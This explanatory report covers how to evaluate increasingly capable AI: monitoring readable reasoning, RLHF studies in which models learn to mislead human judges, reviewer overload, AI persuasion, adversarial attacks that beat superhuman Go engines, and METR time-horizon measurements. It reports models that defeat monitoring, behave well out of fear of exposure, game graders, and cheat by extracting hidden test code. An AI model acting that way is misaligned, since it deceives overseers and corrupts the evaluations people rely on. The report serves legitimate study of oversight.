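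Both findings can be true, but the first makes the second harder to interpret. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 80 cases, while a newer one misbehaves 80 times and monitors catch 40. The number of cases caught has halved, but misbehaviour has fallen by only a fifth. OpenAI's figures don't show that this happened with Astra, and the company has other evidence of improvement. When the model came out, Transformer also saw its remarkable awareness of evaluations as a reason to suspect that it might be behaving well in order to pass them. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

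Some safety experts worried about Astra's design for a different reason. OpenAI used looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, letting a model do more of its work without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), the experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

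Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default. The model can often defeat monitoring when it has an incentive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. If that holds for later models, monitoring would work best on the hard tasks where a dangerous plan would probably need the most thought.

Even when people can read an AI's text, they still have to judge what it shows about alignment. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Argon decides against hijacking a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The sentence is easy to understand, but the reason it gives for behaving well is fear of exposure, so it offers little assurance about what Argon would do if it expected nobody to find out.

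### From separate findings to an overall verdict

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine all this evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low, but no formula converts audit scores and transcripts into that rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic release, Mowshowitz complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. He still thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, and he tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is still low.

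Outsiders are starting to get a closer look at the evidence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

Some researchers think the evidence doesn't have to be perfect, because developers can learn from their mistakes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 after concluding that current strategies would be enough. He argues that progress has been smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover. Leike likewise expects to adapt safeguards gradually as models improve. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent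 with this view, since OpenAI found the fault before release.

This will keep working only if developers continue to notice their failures. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified trust in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, more capable one. Gradual progress gives developers more chances to update their tests, but they could also lose the ability to interpret the results, with no single release making that loss obvious.

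## Do people judge AI output less accurately as it grows more sophisticated?

Researchers can test how accurately people judge AI output by showing them a set of outputs, some right and some wrong, and counting how often they accept a wrong one. In the best-known experiment of this kind, people became much worse at judging a model's answers after the model went through what looked like a standard round of training. Another team later found serious problems with that training.

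### Training a model to look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to get high scores from the reward model. Wen's team suspected that a model could raise its score by making its wrong answers more convincing.

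The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, an average of 34. To judge the reading answers, the researchers recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience judged the programs.

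The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. The team ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers to such questions and the other on general preferences about chatbot replies.

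| Task | Rise in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. In the first row of the table, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The evaluators were still trying, as the programmers spent slightly longer on the later outputs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

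Training had made the models' errors harder to detect. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more believable evidence. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on testing the code instead of reading it. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. Its training had rewarded it for passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people in a hurry check about that much. When Wen's team rewarded models for correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

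Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in this work's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training for the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. They then restored the missing text and switched to a newer model that could process all of it. With these and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer seemed to be gaming its reward.

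Wen's team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check a long text either, but their paper hadn't mentioned that anything was missing. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured how well people judge the repaired model. Chandna's team also accepts that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

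The 2024 results still show that a model trained mainly to sound right can fool people who have only a few minutes to judge its output. But they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, at least for the reading task. The programming result has held up somewhat better, although the software also cut off about a third of the problems, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code.

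Later evidence that this happens in practice is less direct. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating, but a high satisfaction rating doesn't show that the rater misjudged whether an answer was true. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents at Anthropic that learned to cater to their graders by addressing reviewers their instructions had never mentioned and gaming a reward for honesty with excessive disclaimers, but Anthropic noticed and rolled back the training run.

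### Four causes of evaluator error

Wen's experiment concerns output that training has optimised for approval. Evaluators may also misjudge output because they know less than its author, have too much to read, or trust a machine more than they should. Most of these problems can occur with quite ordinary systems, though people often treat them all as one problem of AI becoming too clever to check.

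**Optimisation for approval** rewards unnoticed errors as if they were successes. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which a model can supply without being right. These problems don't require a superhuman system. Wen's models were small even for 2024, and they often got questions wrong that people without a time limit had answered correctly.

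**A gap in skill** exists when the author understands the work better than the evaluator does. If a model outclasses a student but not a professor, the professor can evaluate its work instead. Of the four causes, only a gap in skill can require a superhuman system, and only when no human expert is skilled enough to evaluate the work.

**Volume** leaves even competent evaluators short of time, however good or bad the output is.

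**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept what a machine produces without checking it properly. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less bias. More reliable AI could make the bias worse, because a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in fifty outputs has little reason to read the next one closely.

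These causes can also reinforce one another. Bodkin and colleagues describe randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. If reviewers lose skill in the same way, the gap between their ability and the model's could widen even if the model doesn't improve.

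### Twice as much code to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

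The number of reviewers grew too, but each one's load still roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, though one might expect it to rise if reviewers were letting more bad code through. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat.

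He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but it is much weaker evidence that people were still reviewing accurately. A steady merge rate can mean that reviewers have become lenient. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the revert rate leaves out undiscovered faults and code that works but will be hard to maintain. The share of reverts can also fall while their number rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer went up 1.4 times, while pull requests of all kinds went up 1.8 times.

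Better code could also hide worse reviewing. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes used to contain a serious bug, and reviewers caught 15 of them. If AI later halved the number of buggy changes to 10, and reviewers caught only 5, then 5 bugs would still get through. The revert rate could stay flat even though reviewers had gone from catching three-quarters of the bugs to catching half. To rule this out, the company would need to know how many bugs were in the code before review, which the revert rate doesn't measure.

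Evidence from open-source software is mixed on how closely people review AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, output rose while human review comments per line of code fell. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

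Both findings could be true if reviewers skip many AI-written changes and spend longer on the ones they do open. The extra rounds might mean that reviewers were careful or that the code needed more fixing. All of these figures measure reviewers' attention, and attentive reviewers can still misjudge the code.

### Persuasion and accuracy

An evaluator with plenty of time might still be swayed by a good argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

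The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

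The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can say. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it.

Persuasion is only indirect evidence of poor judgment. Policy questions rarely have answers that can be checked, and a participant who moves towards the AI's position may have heard a good argument for it. The participants were also giving their own opinions, whereas an evaluator looking for mistakes can read at her own pace, consult a source, and ask a colleague who hasn't heard the argument. Those habits should reduce an advantage that depends on rapid delivery, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

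They also found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners were as likely to feel that they had learned a lot from false claims as from true ones. This is worrying for anyone who relies on people to notice falsehoods unprompted, but the listeners were giving general impressions after a conversation and had not been asked to check particular claims.

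The AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That decline would do little to help a company whose evaluator had approved a model the same afternoon the AI persuaded them.

### Experts who rejected the AI's research

People can judge AI work confidently when they know the subject better than the AI does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

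The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, noticed the weak reasoning despite the amount of technical work and called the conclusion "a huge leap".

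The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than a neutral reader. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but think the papers were bad enough that it didn't matter much. A more basic limitation is that, because both papers were bad, a reviewer who rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The study therefore can't show how well these experts separate good AI research from bad. The papers also weren't a demanding test of whether polished writing can fool experts, since both reviewers complained that the writing was hard to follow.

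Most evaluators will be less prepared than the authors, who had spent months on the same questions. A conference reviewer may spend a few hours on a paper outside her speciality. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. AI can't have caused the inconsistency in 2014, so anyone who claims that AI has made research harder to judge has to allow for how inconsistently people judged it before.

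### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have kept the evaluators the same while the models they judged became more capable. Wen et al. held the evaluators and tasks fixed, but their models did not get noticeably better at the tasks. They also list as a limitation that they did not compare more and less skilled evaluators. He et al. followed one company as AI improved, but the amount of code grew at the same time, and nobody had a list of the bugs in it.

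In a better experiment, the same people would judge several generations of models on problems with known answers. They would have the same time for each item and wouldn't know which model wrote it. Some models would be trained on human approval and others on correctness alone. Researchers could then vary the workload separately, and tell some evaluators that a reliable system produced the answers. This would show how much each of the four causes contributes.

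The share of errors that people miss could be misleading, because a stronger model gets the easy problems right and makes its remaining mistakes on hard ones. Suppose a weak model gives 40 wrong answers out of 100 and people accept 10 of them, while a strong model gives 5 and people accept 4. People miss 80% of the strong model's errors, compared with 25% of the weak model's, but they accept fewer wrong answers overall. That would be good for someone who wants mostly correct answers but bad for someone who needs to catch a single dangerous one. Researchers would have to compare errors on problems of similar difficulty to learn whether the model's mistakes had become harder to spot.

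Like most of the existing evidence, even this experiment would cover only how well people judge answers and programs, so it wouldn't show whether they become worse at recognising a misaligned model. Tests with superhuman models would also need an answer key that doesn't come from experts.

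## What do Go and chess engines show about systems stronger than any human?

In chess and Go, the rules determine who won, so experts don't have to judge. The best programs for these games, called engines, are stronger than any human. People can establish this from the results alone, without understanding any of the moves.

### Measuring strength by results

Players turn results into *Elo ratings*, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, the player's expected score per game is

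E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each expect 0.5, and a player who is 400 points behind expects about 0.09. Players who do better than expected gain points, and players who do worse lose them.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated such a rating for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the engine then searches through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the engine examines before it moves. With 512 visits per move, KataGo's estimated rating was about 4,500, while the best human's was 3,845. By the formula, a human rated 655 points lower should expect to score 0.023 points per game, or two to three points in a hundred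 games.

The researchers reached this figure indirectly, using games between engines to link KataGo to ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. This method works only if strength is *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Wang's team later built a Go player that breaks this rule.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

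The team trained a second program, the *adversary*, only to beat KataGo. It started with a random network and learned by playing against frozen versions of KataGo, which could not learn from their losses. The first opponents were early, weak versions, and the team moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's weights.

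The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass at the wrong moment, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But a new adversary trained against the patched KataGo learned a different method, the *cyclic attack*.

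In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In a cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. For much of this time KataGo could easily save its stones, for example by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

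KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on Wang's team thought even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the moves to save the ring.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, eight times as many as were used for the 4,500-point estimate. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers then took five positions from games KataGo had lost and let it search each one for a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

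The adversary is a very poor player, even though its 97.3% score against KataGo would make it about 620 points stronger by the Elo formula. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about the level of a beginner when the researchers let the public play it on an online Go server. KataGo's rating summarized its results against ordinary opponents well but did not predict its losses to the adversary.

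Other engines had the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these engines.

People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server, a version of KataGo unconnected to the researchers. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more engines, including FineArt and Sai.

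### Three attempts to fix the flaw

Superhuman engines have been hard to protect from this attack, even though it is easy to describe and a novice can learn to avoid it in minutes. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Each made KataGo or a similar engine harder to beat in some way, but new adversaries still beat all three.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. From December 2022, its developer, David Wu, started a small fraction of these games (at first 0.08%) from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After Wang's team trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against a version of KataGo from May 2023.

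Tseng's team attacked later versions of KataGo and found a new weakness. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot capture a stone in return, because Go forbids a move that repeats an earlier position. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's more accessible account, describes how this brings a group of the adversary's stones back to life. The adversary using this attack won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 version.

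In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attack won none of 200 games, and the cyclic attack's success at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which beat the May version in 75% of games, also at 4,096 visits, by drawing KataGo into a larger, more elongated ring.

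Tseng's team also trained KataGo against the newest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. With a modest amount of search, the final version beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. But the ninth adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

The researchers trained another adversary that had never played against any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096, so the defence had made KataGo harder to exploit at higher levels of search. Wu pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that this adversary still uses a cyclic attack. The defence may also have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original KataGo beat the final version in 66% of games when both searched equally.

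KataGo and the other engines with this weakness use convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that the rule might fail on large rings. Tseng's team therefore trained an engine from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They rate it as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. An adversary adapted to this engine still beat it in 78% of games when the engine used twice as many visits.

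This makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an engine that practises only against itself may never lose a game for misjudging a ring. A different design may still help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a hybrid of the two kinds of network that substantially lowered a cyclic attack's success rate, which had been about 70%. Tseng's team notes that the hybrid remains vulnerable.

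The table uses figures from Tseng and colleagues to show how well the attacks worked at different amounts of search. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train its target.

| Target | Attack | Target's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
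| KataGo, no defence, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
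| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang's team had put the original attack's share at 14%. The later figure is lower because Tseng's team estimated that training KataGo took more computing power. The 467% in the last row is high because the transformer engine had fairly little training and because the attacker's total includes all the training of the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the new engine took less computing power than training the engine.

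Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility of a robust Go engine. Training KataGo to resist any particular attack took fairly little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. If researchers could find varied attacks with less computing power, they might be able to train an engine against enough of them to protect it.

It is unclear whether the newest versions of KataGo still have the flaw. In May 2024 the project began releasing stronger and larger networks, which Tseng's team did not attack because doing so would have taken more engineering work. KataGo has since added support for transformers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on these later versions.

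In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the strongest human players, reportedly beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, apparently without exploiting the flaw. Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that the best human needs roughly two extra stones to compete with KataGo in normal play. Pelrine had beaten an earlier KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

### Catching an engine in a contradiction

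The result of a game shows who played better overall, but not which moves were mistakes. If an engine evaluates a position better than any human, nobody can tell whether its evaluation is right just by looking at it. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, instead looked for sets of evaluations that can't all be right.

Their method starts from a rule about correct answers. Suppose that whenever some inputs x₁, …, xₙ have a property P, the correct answers for those inputs must have a property Q. A model f is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

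P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without getting through the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament, it should give them at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second number is lower, at least one of the two is wrong, whatever happens at the tournament.

Fluri's team tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They used four rules that an amateur can verify:

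- If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating.
- If White and Black swap positions, the player to move should have the same chances as before.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the rating.
- If the engine recommends a move as the best one, playing it should barely change the rating.

Leela was consistent most of the time. When the researchers swapped the two sides in 400,000 positions from a database of games, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases. When they rotated or reflected 200,000 boards without pawns, it changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5, a quarter of the scale, in 0.09%. They generated these boards at random, and such positions are rare in master games, so the 20.2% is weak evidence of how often Leela errs in normal play.

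Some failures would matter in a real game, though. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After the researchers played that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%. The move was a blunder that allowed White to checkmate.

Eight times as much search reduced the number of these contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When the researchers used an algorithm that kept modifying positions to make Leela's ratings disagree, they found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as they did with random boards.

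The researchers ran similar tests on language models, which were not superhuman at the tasks. GPT-4 estimated the probability that various events would happen and, separately, that they would not. The two probabilities should add up to one, but their sum was off by more than 0.2 for 10.9% of the pairs. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to consider both versions of a question together, this fell to 2.9%. But the same prompt made its forecasts less consistent across rewordings of a question, so fixing one kind of contradiction didn't make the model more consistent in general. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 denied a suspect bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

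A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. A useless model can also pass the tests. For example, an engine that rated every chess position as a draw would satisfy all four rules for Leela.

### Average strength and worst-case reliability

A system's *average strength* is how well it does against the opponents or problems it usually meets, and its *worst-case reliability* is how well it does against ones chosen to make it fail. Elo ratings measure average strength. In 2022, KataGo's average strength was far above any human's, but its worst-case reliability was very low.

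Tseng and colleagues propose a standard for worst-case reliability that they call *human robustness*. Under their definition, an observer who knows everything about a game may, at any point, hand a few decisions to a person of ordinary skill without hinting at what will happen. An engine is human-robust if there is no point at which that person would consistently and intentionally do much better than the engine. None of the defended engines met this standard, because an amateur could have saved the ring or kept the two stones.

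KataGo's record can make verified strength look like poor evidence of reliability. After KataGo came out in 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals practised against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang's team knows, nobody exploited these weaknesses during that time. The results correctly showed that KataGo was strong, but they came from opponents who were mostly trying to play good Go.

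The same history is also encouraging, because the people who found the flaw and their adversary were all much weaker players than KataGo. They didn't need to understand KataGo's moves, because the result of each game showed whether the adversary's approach had worked. They could also play as many games as their resources allowed against a copy that never adapted, and losing did no harm. Once the adversary had found the weakness, Pelrine could understand it and use it. Weaker evaluators can therefore expose flaws in a stronger system when failure is this clear and attempts are this easy to repeat, but whether claims about alignment can ever be tested under such conditions is a separate question.

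Go may also be a special case. Wang's team acknowledges that Go engines could be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng's team thinks Go should be one of the easier places to build a reliable system, because engines are far better than people and an attacker has only a limited number of legal moves. Studies of one family of game engines can't show how common such flaws are in other systems.

Even when outcomes are clear, an unsuccessful search for flaws can mislead. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by a single graphics processor), then suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo even when KataGo used a lot of search. If the researchers had stopped earlier, they could have concluded that KataGo was safe when it searched enough. Similarly, in the nine rounds of attack and defence, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly against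 the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat, which made those versions look robust. The ninth adversary later beat all three versions.

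## Can ability still be measured once models outgrow human-made tests?

Go engines can always play one another, so their ratings can keep rising after they pass the best human. But most tests of language models consist of tasks that people wrote. Once a model completes nearly all of them, its score can barely rise however much it improves. Someone then has to write harder tasks and measure how well people do on them.

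### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes for a 50% success rate. The best models' time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

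The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an estimate is made:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task.
2. It runs the model on each task six times and records which runs succeed.
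3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Two statisticians at Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. A more able model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 3 and β is 0.5, that is 64 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the left side is ln 4, and the same model's time horizon is about 9 minutes.

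The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour time horizon can also have a success rate well above or below 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

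### Too few long tasks

METR can locate the 50% point only if the model fails a good number of tasks. If it succeeds at almost all of them, its success rate must fall to 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, but METR can't tell where. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in early 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

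METR (2026) had already enlarged its suite that January from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Timing people on such tasks is expensive because several professionals may each have to work for a day or more, and some will fail.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. METR could say only that the model's time horizon was "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

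The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the suite had plenty of room left for anyone who demanded 80% or 95% success. Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon of only about 4 hours supports this. But requiring a higher success rate would keep the suite useful for only a limited time. METR says that measuring 99% reliability would take many more tasks and that a few broken ones could distort the result. If 2 tasks in every 100 are impossible because of a mistake in the instructions, even a perfect model will appear only 98% reliable.

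The human times are another weak point. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that they come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers and that the tasks are unrealistic. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in these times. METR averages only the successful attempts, although the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for the failures raised time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

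The rate of improvement changed much less, with the doubling time moving by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's time horizon is too, so the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it, for example if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

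Changing the tasks has a larger effect on the trend. With the January suite, METR's time horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, and the doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

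### How to count cheating

METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate solutions containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

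| How METR counted the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest of the three figures is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

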